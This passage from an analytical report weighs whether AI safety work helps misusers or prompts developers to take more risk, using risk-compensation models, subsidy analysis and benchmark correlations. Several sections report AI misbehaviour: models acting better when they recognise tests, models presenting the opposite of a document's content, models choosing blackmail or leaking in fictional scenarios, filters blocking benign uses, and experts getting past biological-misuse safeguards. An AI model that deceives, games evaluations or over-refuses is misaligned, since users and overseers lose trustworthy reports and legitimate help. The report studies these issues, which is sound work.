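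Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic became less confident about the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the models, rated that risk as low instead of very low.

### Attackers who have other models

Attackers may already have unaligned models, in which case aligning one more system might give them nothing new. They will use whichever system helps them most, so misuse harm depends on that system. Suppose that, in the example without safeguards, other systems already allow misuse harm of 40. The first ten units of alignment work, up to d = 10, then give attackers nothing extra. The best stopping point is still 11.5. If other systems allow harm of 60, the developer can continue to d = 20 before the work starts to help attackers. Total risk is higher in this case, but alignment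 work causes less of it.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what else the attacker could use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. An attacker who is willing to wait that long can use an open model, but one who isn't may find that the newest closed model offers something unavailable elsewhere. As in the earlier comparison of rich and poor attackers, a leak matters most when it contains something the attacker couldn't have obtained another way.

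It is misleading to call an open model unaligned when it reliably follows a criminal's instructions. Somebody trained it to follow instructions, perhaps with methods that another company published. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment work, because that work makes systems predictable and useful. The existence of such open models shows that one more aligned system adds little misuse, but alignment research as a whole may still add a lot.

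### Restricting access

How much an attacker can do with a model depends on their access to it. Any customer can send it requests. Retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal workings usually requires the access its designers have. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, everyone has that access.

Companies can also give different customers different versions of a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that want to do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. In the formula, this raises r for the public without reducing the benefit of alignment.

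With the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its automatic filters would block some benign or borderline uses out of caution, which made the model somewhat less useful to the public.

Restricting access also does not prevent misuse by the company itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward case, because designers can change the system at will and know how. Limiting powerful systems to a few people also concentrates power, which they regard as a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. A restriction that seems to help against ordinary criminals may therefore increase the danger from the people who impose it. Publishing the weights spreads power and helps independent safety researchers, but it also makes the system available to everyone who wants to do harm.

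### Values, obedience and robustness

A developer can align a system with a set of values instead of with its user's wishes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment, between what the AI brings about and what a bad user wants. It suggests that developers limit reckless uses by not always deferring to users. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) expects that alignment training will often lead an AI agent to refuse a malicious user. If so, alignment work helps attackers only by making systems more obedient, and giving a system good values reduces both misalignment and misuse.

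This answers much of the argument for a tradeoff, but it creates a problem for honest users. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that were explicitly told to report only what a document stated, but sometimes presented the exact opposite with no sign that they had changed anything. The paper attributes this to priorities the models learned in alignment training. A historian who wanted a piece of propaganda summarized would get a false account of it, whereas an open refusal would at least let the historian look elsewhere.

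Developers also have reasons to want obedient systems. Customers pay for systems that do what they ask, and many safety researchers want corrigible systems, which let people correct their goals, so that a mistake in training isn't permanent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that whoever gains control of a corrigible system can also repurpose it. A system that defended its values against everyone would be harder to misuse but far more dangerous if those values were wrong.

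Robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behavior reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, may avoid the tradeoff. A robust system keeps its intended goals when circumstances change, which lowers misalignment harm, and it resists attempts to talk it out of them, which raises r. Robustness doesn't give anyone finer control over the system, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for it to cause a misuse catastrophe. They do note an indirect danger, which is that a bad choice of goals would be hard to undo because nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system. Robustness therefore reduces both harms only if the developers chose the goals well.

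Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more confident about governance. Independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on who buys access seem to reduce one danger without increasing the other. They expect such measures to affect misuse more than a sudden takeover. They reason that misuse depends on many people's motives and opportunities, while little could restrain a system already powerful enough to take over.

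### Evidence from recent models

If alignment makes misuse easier, better-aligned models should be more willing to help misusers or easier to turn to harmful uses. Anthropic's system cards report on both alignment and misuse, so they allow a rough check. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored better than several earlier Claude models on an automated behavioral audit, and Anthropic described it as its most aligned model to date. It also cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. Mythos 5.1, from September, showed slightly more misaligned behavior overall than Opus 5 and cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily.

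So alignment and resistance to misuse rose and fell together, the opposite of what the tradeoff predicts. But Anthropic assesses cooperation with misuse as part of alignment, so a model that refuses more malicious requests will tend to look better aligned for that reason alone. The more detailed results for Mythos 5.1 fit the tradeoff better. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but more willing than Opus 5 to believe users who said they had authorization and couldn't prove it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would worry about a model that follows its instructions more faithfully and trusts its users more.

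Claude Opus 5.5 is a clearer example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, of the models compared, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, and it still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The model's greater willingness to help evidently extended to malicious requests, but the comparison doesn't show that alignment work caused this, since the models also differ in their abilities.

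Anthropic tested two versions of Opus 5, the finished model and a "helpful-only" version, on a simulated campaign to influence public opinion covertly. The finished model refused the work. The helpful-only version was far from able to run such a campaign by itself. Refusal training therefore worked in this test, but the campaign would probably have failed even without it.

Independent testing also suggests that developers can make misuse much harder. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as long to get past the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse. But the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and the improvement applies only to certain models and kinds of request. The result also covers a company's safeguards as a whole, which can include filters outside the model,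 so it can't show how much of the improvement came from alignment.

All of these results come from tests, and none measures how often people misused the models in practice. A model that refuses more requests could still do more harm if it is more capable or has many more users.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how often a model treated an audit as a test and this shaped its behavior. It happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior.

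In an earlier experiment, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 cooperated modestly more with misuse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. If newer models respond the same way, the audits understate how readily they would help a misuser, especially for the models most aware of being tested. This bias probably doesn't explain why Opus 5 resisted misuse better than Mythos 5.1, because Opus 5 was less aware of being tested.

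## When safer technology leads developers to take more risk

Alignment work can help attackers such as fraudsters, but safety work can also raise risk when nobody means any harm. A company that has made its AI systems safer may use the improvement to release a more powerful one, and the extra power brings back some of the danger. This is risk compensation, which means taking greater risks because a safety measure has reduced the danger. In the classic example, Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

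### One developer's choice

The simplest case has one AI company and no rivals. Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, supposes that people outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or is safe, and the chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

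The company values the catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI. If k is positive, the company thinks life without AI is better than the catastrophe. If k is negative, it thinks life without AI is worse. It chooses C to maximize

(C + k) · exp(−C/S)

One more unit of capability raises the value of survival by a share 1/(C + k) and cuts the chance of survival by a share 1/S. The company stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is less than k. Whenever it deploys something, the chance of survival is therefore

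P = exp[−(1 − k/S)]

The table applies this formula with values chosen for this report.

| Safety work, S | Survival if life without AI is better than catastrophe (k = 20) | Survival if they are equally bad (k = 0) | Survival if life without AI is worse (k = −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 37% | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 40 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 80 | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| 160 | 42% | 37% | 32% |

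More safety work raises the risk in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it only in the third, where the company is desperate for AI. Doubling S halves the proportion by which each extra unit of capability reduces the chance of survival, so the company expands until C + k has doubled. If k is zero, capability doubles and the risk stays the same. If k is positive, capability has to more than double because k is fixed, so the risk rises.

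Trammell regards a positive k as the typical case and compares it with aviation. If airplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly in them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The company isn't making a mistake by its own standards. As S rises from 20 to 40 in the first case, its expected payoff rises from 20 to 24. But the catastrophe would also kill people who had no say in the choice. Anyone who gains as much from AI as the company does, but values life without AI at more than about 31, would prefer that the extra safety work had never happened (this report's calculation).

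In this model, a company that doubles its safety work can double its capability at the same risk. The exact formula for survival matters little as long as more safety work allows more capability at the same risk. For example, if P is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the company chooses C = √(S/3), and survival stays at two-thirds however large S is.

### What limits compensation

The company in this model always gains from more capability, but in real products, extra speed or power eventually stops being useful. Suppose that capability above 60 is worth nothing to the company and k is 20. Survival falls from 100% at S = 20 to 47% at S = 80, where capability reaches 60. Beyond that point, more safety work no longer leads the company to add capability, so survival rises to 69% at S = 160 and 83% at S = 320.

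Trammell thinks aviation followed such a U-shaped path. Early improvements made both flying and crashes common. Later ones made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain little from a pilot who flew as recklessly as possible. In NASCAR races, by contrast, driving slightly faster can decide who wins, so drivers have a strong reason to use any extra safety to drive faster.

How much extra risk a company takes also depends on which systems the work makes safer. Suppose there is an additional 10% chance of disaster at every level of capability. Removing it multiplies the company's expected payoff by the same factor at every level, so the company has no reason to change its choice, and the full safety benefit remains (this report's own calculation). Trammell therefore favors work that protects the medium-capability systems a company was going to deploy anyway, without making it much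 safer to deploy the powerful ones it was holding back.

Safety work is most harmful when it only looks effective. With capability k at 20 and safety S at 40, the chance of survival is 61%. If the company wrongly believes that a worthless technique has doubled S, it raises k to 60, and the chance of survival drops to 22%.

One reader objected to Trammell that AI companies may not be holding back much. A company that already builds the most powerful system it can has no way to take more risk when safety improves. Trammell largely agreed that this was the situation then, but thought there was a good chance it would change. It may be changing now. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the leaders of several rival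 companies voiced support. If companies do hold back out of caution, they will have more room to respond to safety improvements by taking more risk.

### Two developers in a race

Competition usually strengthens the temptation to take more risk, because a cautious developer may lose the race to a reckless one. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) introduces an interactive model of such a race, built with the group Modeling Cooperation. A curve in the model shows the greatest safety a developer can achieve at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, making a system with the same performance safer. Developers then move along the new curve to more powerful and riskier systems, which can cancel the whole improvement.

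Developers deliberately look for such breakthroughs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends reducing how much performance safe designs give up, and measuring the tradeoff in conditions close to real use.

Total risk falls once developers reach a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A small breakthrough may leave cautious developers short of the boundary, where they can still trade safety for performance. A large one takes them to the boundary, and the rest of the improvement goes to safety.

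An example constructed for this report shows both the full offset and a reversal. Each of two developers chooses a performance p between 0 and 10, and its system avoids disaster with probability exp(−p/S). The winner gains 1 if neither system causes a disaster, and each developer loses 1 if either does. The table compares the ratio form of the contest with the difference form, using a steepness of 0.05.

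| Safety work, S | Ratio form: performance of each | Ratio form: chance of no disaster | Difference form: performance of each | Difference form: chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 72% | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 10 | 72% | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| 150 | 10 | 88% | 10 | 88% |
| 300 | 10 | 94% | 10 | 94% |

Under the ratio form, developers use every improvement up to S = 60 for performance, and safety rises only after they reach the boundary. Under the difference form, a small lead adds so little to the chance of winning that at S = 100 neither developer leaves the safe baseline, much as neither side armed in Hirshleifer's example. At S = 150 the lead is worth the risk, so both developers race to the boundary and are less safe than before. Even larger improvements restore some of the lost safety.

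The modelers disagree about how seriously to take such a reversal. Modeling Cooperation call it highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety improvement that helps at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. Trammell's result does not depend on a contest, but it also relies on safety work that helps at every level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that compete to deploy risky technologies. They expect risk compensation to weaken or reverse safety improvements when the competitors are not already deploying the riskiest versions. All of these conclusions come from the models' assumptions, not from data on AI companies.

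If the boundary matters this much, safety research helps most when it is used by the developers who care least about safety, because they are already at the boundary. But they may also be the least likely to use it. The forum post *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious companies are partly insulated from the same incentives by their leaders' values.

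Safety progress can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because firms that stay level with the threshold give up less growth. But reducing the danger of being ahead of the threshold makes racing more attractive.

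Suppose that each unit of progress by both firms raises their profits by about 10%, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed of one unit a year. If the yearly chance of disaster from moving ahead of safety is constant, the firms earn more by staying level with safety than by racing when that chance is above about 5%. Safety work that cut it from 6% to 4% would make racing more profitable, and so could replace no risk with a risk of 4% a year. Work that instead raised the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.7 units a year would lower the cutoff to 3%, so staying level would be more profitable even if the chance of disaster were 4%. The cutoffs are calculated here from the model's payoff formulas.

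### Subsidies for leaders and laggards

A government or a seller of computing power could try to make the race safer by helping one of the developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A subsidy meant to improve safety can therefore end up funding performance, because a developer can use the cheaper computing power for either.

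In their model, performance is p = BXₚ^β, where Xₚ is the compute a developer uses for performance. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

s = AXₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Here Xₛ is the compute used for safety, and A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponents α and β describe how well safety and performance grow with compute. The size of the tradeoff is θ, and when θ is high, powerful systems are much harder to make safe. Each developer's chance of winning follows the ratio form.

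If the developers are identical, cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. With α and β both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. A developer that doubles its compute and divides it in the same proportions as before raises its odds of safety by 19% at θ = 0.5 and lowers them by 16% at θ = 1.5 (this report's arithmetic).

Subsidizing only one developer can make a disaster more likely if the subsidy is small. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the subsidizer wants, because rivals can hardly compete and the favored developer can use its cheap compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues add that this may not hold if developers value performance for its own sake, since a developer without rivals would then still have a reason to pursue it.

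For moderate subsidies, the analysis compares helping a leading developer, which gets more performance from its compute, with helping a lagging one. If either developer can cause a disaster and the tradeoff is weak, it is better to help the laggard, because a wider gap would push the laggard to cut corners. If the tradeoff is strong, a close race makes both developers cut corners, so it is better to help the leader. But when the tradeoff is very strong, giving no subsidy is safest in the main example, where the subsidy halves the price of compute.

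Helping the more safety-conscious developer works reliably only under narrow conditions. The developers must differ greatly in how difficult they think safety is, and the winner's system must be the only one that could cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. Without the subsidy, that developer would sacrifice safety to keep up, whereas the more worried one sacrifices less safety when it falls behind.

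Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they used a computer to search for choices that neither developer would want to change. They tested each claim at many combinations of values and describe the claims as robust observations, not proofs. Their warning against reasoning from extreme cases still seems sound, since large and small subsidies to the same developer can have opposite effects in their model.

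### Safety research that adds capability

Capability spillover happens when safety research also makes AI systems more powerful. It enables a developer to build a more powerful system, whereas compensation makes the developer willing to deploy one. Capability spillover can happen inside a single company, unlike the spillovers between rival firms described earlier.

Suppose again that k is 20 and that the company can't profitably go beyond a capability of 60. At S = 160 the company is at this limit, and survival is 69%. Safety research that doubled S would raise survival to 83% if the limit stayed at 60, but only to 75% if the research also raised the limit to 90. If the research more than doubled the limit, survival would fall below 69%. At the limit, safety research lowers risk only if it raises S by a larger percentage than it raises the limit (this report's own working).

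A company that stops short of the limit of its ability out of caution gains nothing when that limit rises, so spillovers matter when developers are held back by ability. Compensation matters when they are held back by caution. If, as the objection goes, AI companies are already going as fast as they can, then compensation is not a concern but spillovers are a greater one.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such spillovers "capabilities externalities" and warns that pursuing a safety goal can bring AI risks closer. A researcher can improve a model's score on a safety test with or without making the model more capable in general. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both safety and general capabilities, because it should improve safety more than ordinary progress would have.

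The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers valued it as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down. Critics reply that people prefer intelligent answers, so training on their preferences makes models smarter.

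*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from feedback, acknowledges that better models of human preferences may further increase AI capabilities and hasten the dangers of advanced AI. It also notes that they may reduce the expertise needed to train a system, which would help people with antisocial aims. The researchers hope the same methods will make AI better at tasks such as alignment research, where success is hard to specify.

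To test for a leak, we can ask what would have happened if safety researchers had never worked on human feedback. According to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommendation, advertising, search and translation systems also use human feedback. Companies therefore had commercial reasons to develop such methods for language models, and safety researchers may only have brought the technique forward. Nobody seems to have measured by how much. Trammell raises a separate possibility, that human feedback made models more reliable and so made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The technique could have increased risk in both ways.

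The spillover can also be part of the appeal of safety research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow capability growth, since companies can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for research. Solving those problems would then make the systems safer and remove an obstacle to building more powerful ones.

### Do safety scores track capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means they always score as less safe.

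| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
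| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 0.68. A company could therefore improve several of these safety scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If the company believes its own advertising, it makes the same mistake as Trammell's developer who takes a worthless technique for real safety work.

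The benchmarks that track capability mostly test what a model knows, while those that test how it behaves tend not to track capability. Later studies also find that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how AI applies human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average safety score was 0.09 lower.

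Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' knowledge scores with their behavior in several tests. Models that knew more were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But among 21 models, those that knew more were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct). Among 40 models, this second correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could itself be due to chance. In another comparison, an apparent tradeoff between two safety tests among seven models vanished among 18. Small samples can easily produce such patterns, so the negative correlations deserve some caution.

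These studies mostly measure whether more capable models are safer, not whether safety research makes models more capable, which is the spillover at issue here. A high correlation between capability and safety scores suggests that work aimed at raising a safety score may amount to capability research. Spillovers are still possible when the correlation is low, since a technique that makes models less deceptive might also make them better at planning. To measure a spillover directly, researchers would have to test a model's general abilities before and after applying a safety technique.

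The evidence on training aimed at particular behavior is more encouraging. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds that such training reduced the agents' vulnerability much more than general growth in capability would predict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks how often work that stops models from inventing facts also improves the abilities they would need to deceive people, a question that remains open.

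### Rules, customers and conditions of release

Developers under pressure from regulators, staff or the public don't choose freely between safety and capability. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* finds the tradeoff a poor description of these developers, though a good one of a responsible developer rushing to stay ahead of a rival. A developer under such pressure will adopt whatever satisfies those groups, which may have little to do with what reduces risk most. A safety improvement might then go unused and have no effect, rather than lead the developer to take more risk.

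A limit on capability also preserves safety improvements better than a limit on risk, which guarantees a minimum of safety but lets a company use every further improvement to increase capability. Suppose a regulator lets Trammell's company deploy any system with at least a 90% chance of survival. At S = 100, the company can choose a capability of up to 10.5. If safety work doubles S, it can choose 21, and survival is still 90%. If the rule had instead limited capability to 10.5, survival would have risen to 95% (this report's own working).

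The same reasoning applies to a company that makes safety a condition of release. Its standard can stop a dangerous product, but better safeguards will allow the company to release a more powerful one. Redwood Research doubts that governments will ever enforce an accurate limit on the risk of an AI takeover. It expects the real risks to be so high that a government would take much more drastic action if it understood them.

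*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and others that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting companies can reduce safety. Appropriate standards for both can make the system safer and better-performing than it would be without regulation, because they commit each side to doing its part.

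Customers can also discourage developers from taking risks. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but often crashed, and Jensen and colleagues represent such markets with a low or even negative θ. A developer in such a market gains little by neglecting safety. Customer pressure works best against failures that customers notice and suffer from themselves, and does much less to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

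### Has anyone observed compensation?

The evidence from outside AI is mixed. According to Trammell, studies of NASCAR found an especially large effect, while many studies elsewhere, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or none. Trammell suspects studies can miss compensation because it takes time. Drivers must notice their cars are safer before they change their habits, and governments may take years to raise speed limits. Trammell still thinks compensation usually cancels only part of a safety improvement.

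Hedlund's 2000 review helps explain the differences. As *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes it, compensation depends on whether people can see the safety measure, what effect they think it has, whether they have a reason to change their behavior, and how much control they have. AI developers seem likely to compensate on all four counts, because they know which safety techniques they use, test them, profit from capability, and decide what to release.

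Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for a related effect in a game, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. If players compensated for lower risk, those with a lower maximum should have chosen unsafe development more often.

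The players made unsafe choices equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. They made them somewhat more often at 10%, but this difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds. Their opponent's behavior had a clearer effect, since players were more likely to make an unsafe choice right after their opponent made one. Falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe choices. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people take more risk when the technology is safer. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the players were not running AI companies.

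The best evidence for AI companies is weaker. Safeguards appear to be why Anthropic is willing to release Claude Fable 5.2 more widely than Mythos 5.2. This is consistent with risk compensation, but also with the safeguards working well and the public version adding hardly any risk.

To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know how much danger the safeguards remove and how much the wider release adds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Without that figure, researchers can't calculate what share of the reduction developers have offset by taking more risk.

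## Dividing a safety budget when some of it leaks

A funder usually has to divide its money among several safety programs before anyone has measured how much each one helps the attacker. It can still use the net-risk condition to rank them.

### Ranking programs by what they prevent after leaks

Suppose several programs protect against the same attacker, and each leaks some strength to it. One more million dollars for program i lowers expected harm by

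Pᵢ − σᵢh

Here Pᵢ is the harm that the million prevents directly, σᵢ is the attacking strength that it leaks, and h is the harm done by one more unit of attacking strength. If this figure is higher for one program than for another, moving a million from the second to the first lowers total harm. The funder should therefore start with the highest figure, pay for as much of that program as it can use, and then go down the list. It should stop when the money runs out or when the next million would prevent less harm than it is worth. A program with a negative figure should get nothing, even if the money is free. (The rule and the examples in this part and the next are this report's own working.)

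Suppose each $1 million spent on program A prevents 10 units of harm but causes 8 by helping the attacker, while the same amount spent on program B prevents 6 and causes 1. The net benefit per million is 2 units for A and 5 for B, so the funder should fund B first. If the funder has $5 million and B can use only $3 million, the other $2 million goes to A, for a total net benefit of 19 units. A funder who considered only direct protection would give all $5 million to A, for a net benefit of 10.

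Halving A's leak prevents 4 more units of harm for each million dollars spent on A, or 8 units on the current $2 million. A then prevents a net 6 units per million, more than B, so moving B's $3 million to A prevents another 3 units. The total rises from 19 to 30. Halving the leak would be worth up to $1.8 million of the $5 million budget, although that spending stops no attacks directly.

The order can change as the defender spends the budget, because h depends on everything else the defender has bought. In the example, A's leak rate might be 0.8 and B's 0.1, with h at 10. If some other measure cut h to 5 without changing the direct protection, A's net figure would be 6 and B's 5.5. In practice the direct protection would probably change too, so a funder should recalculate the whole list after any large grant.

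Leaked harm includes stolen tools and, for alignment work, misuse by people who find the system easier to direct. If a developer takes more risk because its systems are safer, the added harm should also be subtracted from the benefit of safety spending, even though it isn't a leak to an attacker.

### Programs that the ranking misjudges

The ranking works if each program's net figure stays the same or falls as the program grows. But some leaky programs do harm when small and good when large. In the earlier example with many separate attacks, harm rose by more than a third before it fell. Suppose harm there starts at 100, and the rival program has no leak, works against a different danger and prevents 3 units of harm per unit of spending at any size.

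| Budget | Harm prevented if all goes to the leaky program | If all goes to the rival | If each gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 30 | −14 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 49 |
| 30 | 96 | 90 | 103 |

The funder should give the leaky program nothing if the budget is 10 and everything if it is 20, with the switch at about 12. Splitting a budget of 10 evenly leaves people worse off than spending nothing, because the leaky program gets enough to help the attacker but too little to stop the attacks. Once the leaky program has about 20 units, further spending again does more good in the rival program, so the best division of 30 units is about 20 for the leaky program and 10 for the rival, which prevents 110.

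A small pilot of such a program would be misleading, so the funder needs either an estimate of the whole curve or a full-strength trial in one area.

When protection levels off, the opposite mistake occurs. In the earlier example where a fifth of attacks got through any defense, the first unit of spending prevents about 28 out of 100 units of harm, which puts the program at the top of any list. But the funder should never spend more than about 7.9 units on it, the point where harm is lowest, and should stop at about 4.9 if the rival program is available.

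The program prevents 66 units of harm with 4.9 units of spending but only 60 with 20, so the last 15 units of spending make things slightly worse. The average doesn't show this decline, because at 20 units of spending it is still 3 units of harm prevented per unit spent, which seems as good as the rival.

### When protecting one site endangers another

A program's net figure can be negative even without a leak, if it protects one site by diverting attackers to a more valuable one. *Choosing What to Protect*, by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, models this displacement with a defender who divides resources between two sites. The attacker sees the division and strikes the site where the target's value to the attacker, times the chance of success, is higher. The defender knows what it would lose at each site but not how much the attacker values each one.

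They find that a site can be too secure. The defender would sometimes do better to throw resources away than to add them to a site that is already well protected, and would sometimes refuse free protection.

For example, suppose the frontier town has a barn worth 20 and a granary worth 100. A raid on the granary succeeds half the time, and the town can't lower that rate. The town knows only that the raiders' value for each building is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, which is the same for both. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens as the town changes the guard on the barn.

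| Chance that a raid on the barn succeeds | Chance that the raiders choose the barn | Town's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 30.0 |
| 79% | 68% | 26.6 |
| 100% | 75% | 27.5 |

The town's expected loss is lowest when it barely guards the barn. A strong guard at the barn, even a free one, raises the expected loss by 70%, because nine in ten raids then go to the granary.

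The strong guard also hurts the raiders, cutting their expected gain by more than two-fifths. They would have preferred the town to burn the money, so none of it has leaked to them. But a council ranking its programs still has to count the extra harm at the granary against the barn's guards, just as it would count a leak.

Bier and colleagues find that it is often best to leave the less valuable site undefended, especially when the budget is small and the two sites differ widely in value. In the 2005 report on the model, Bier contrasts this with a set of American antiterrorism grants in which Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the total, regardless of risk. Bier also imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those of more than 100 stories get it. If terrorists then attack 99-story buildings instead, the technology protects the owners of the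 tallest towers but hardly makes the country safer.

These results depend on the attacker always attacking something. The basic model gives the attacker no reason to refrain and, as Hausken notes, doesn't model how much effort goes into an attack. Bier and colleagues relax the first assumption by giving the attacker an option it may prefer to attacking. Protecting one site then diverts some attackers elsewhere and deters others from attacking at all. In a follow-up on transport targets, *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, the defender therefore chooses among protecting targets, deterring attacks and deflecting them toward less important places.

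If a single defender has a great many sites that look equally attractive, each one is very unlikely to be attacked but costs just as much to guard, so the defender should guard none of them. Bier suggests that money may then do more good if it makes attacks of every kind less worthwhile, which doesn't shift them to other sites. Examples include a credible threat of retaliation and aid that an attacker would lose.

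### Too much private defense and too little shared detection

A town council that owns both the barn and the granary considers the granary when it guards the barn, but separate owners have no reason to consider each other's building. Bier and colleagues show that, for two similar sites, separate owners together spend more on defense than a single owner would and end up worse off, because each spends partly to make the other the easier target.

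For example, suppose two owners would each lose 100 if an attack on their site succeeded, and every 10 an owner spends cuts the attack's chance of success at its site by 63%. The attacker's preferences are as uncertain as the raiders' were. A single owner of both sites would spend 32 in total and leave the attack a 20% chance of success. Separate owners would spend 46 and cut that chance to 10%. Their spending and expected damage add up to 56, compared with 52 for the single owner (this report's calculation). A regulator that counted only successful attacks would think the separate owners were doing well.

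The waste can grow without limit as the number of sites increases. A single defender of very many identical sites would spend nothing, but if each site has a separate owner, each may still pay to make its site a less attractive target than its neighbors.

Bono expects companies to waste money on private defenses in computer security too, and to spend too little on shared detection, a pool of warnings that each company has reason to neglect. A planner would therefore move money from private defenses to shared detection. Bono argues for both claims outside the formal model, which has only one defender. The proof by Bier and colleagues supports the claim about private defenses for physical targets.

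The formal model does show why shared detection could be a good buy. Suppose a company has N systems and its capacity to deal with warnings is spread evenly over them. Let γ (gamma) be the share of a warning on one system that is useful on another. When neither side has yet invested in AI, the attacker's advantage per unit of new investment is proportional to

N / [1 + γ(N − 1)]

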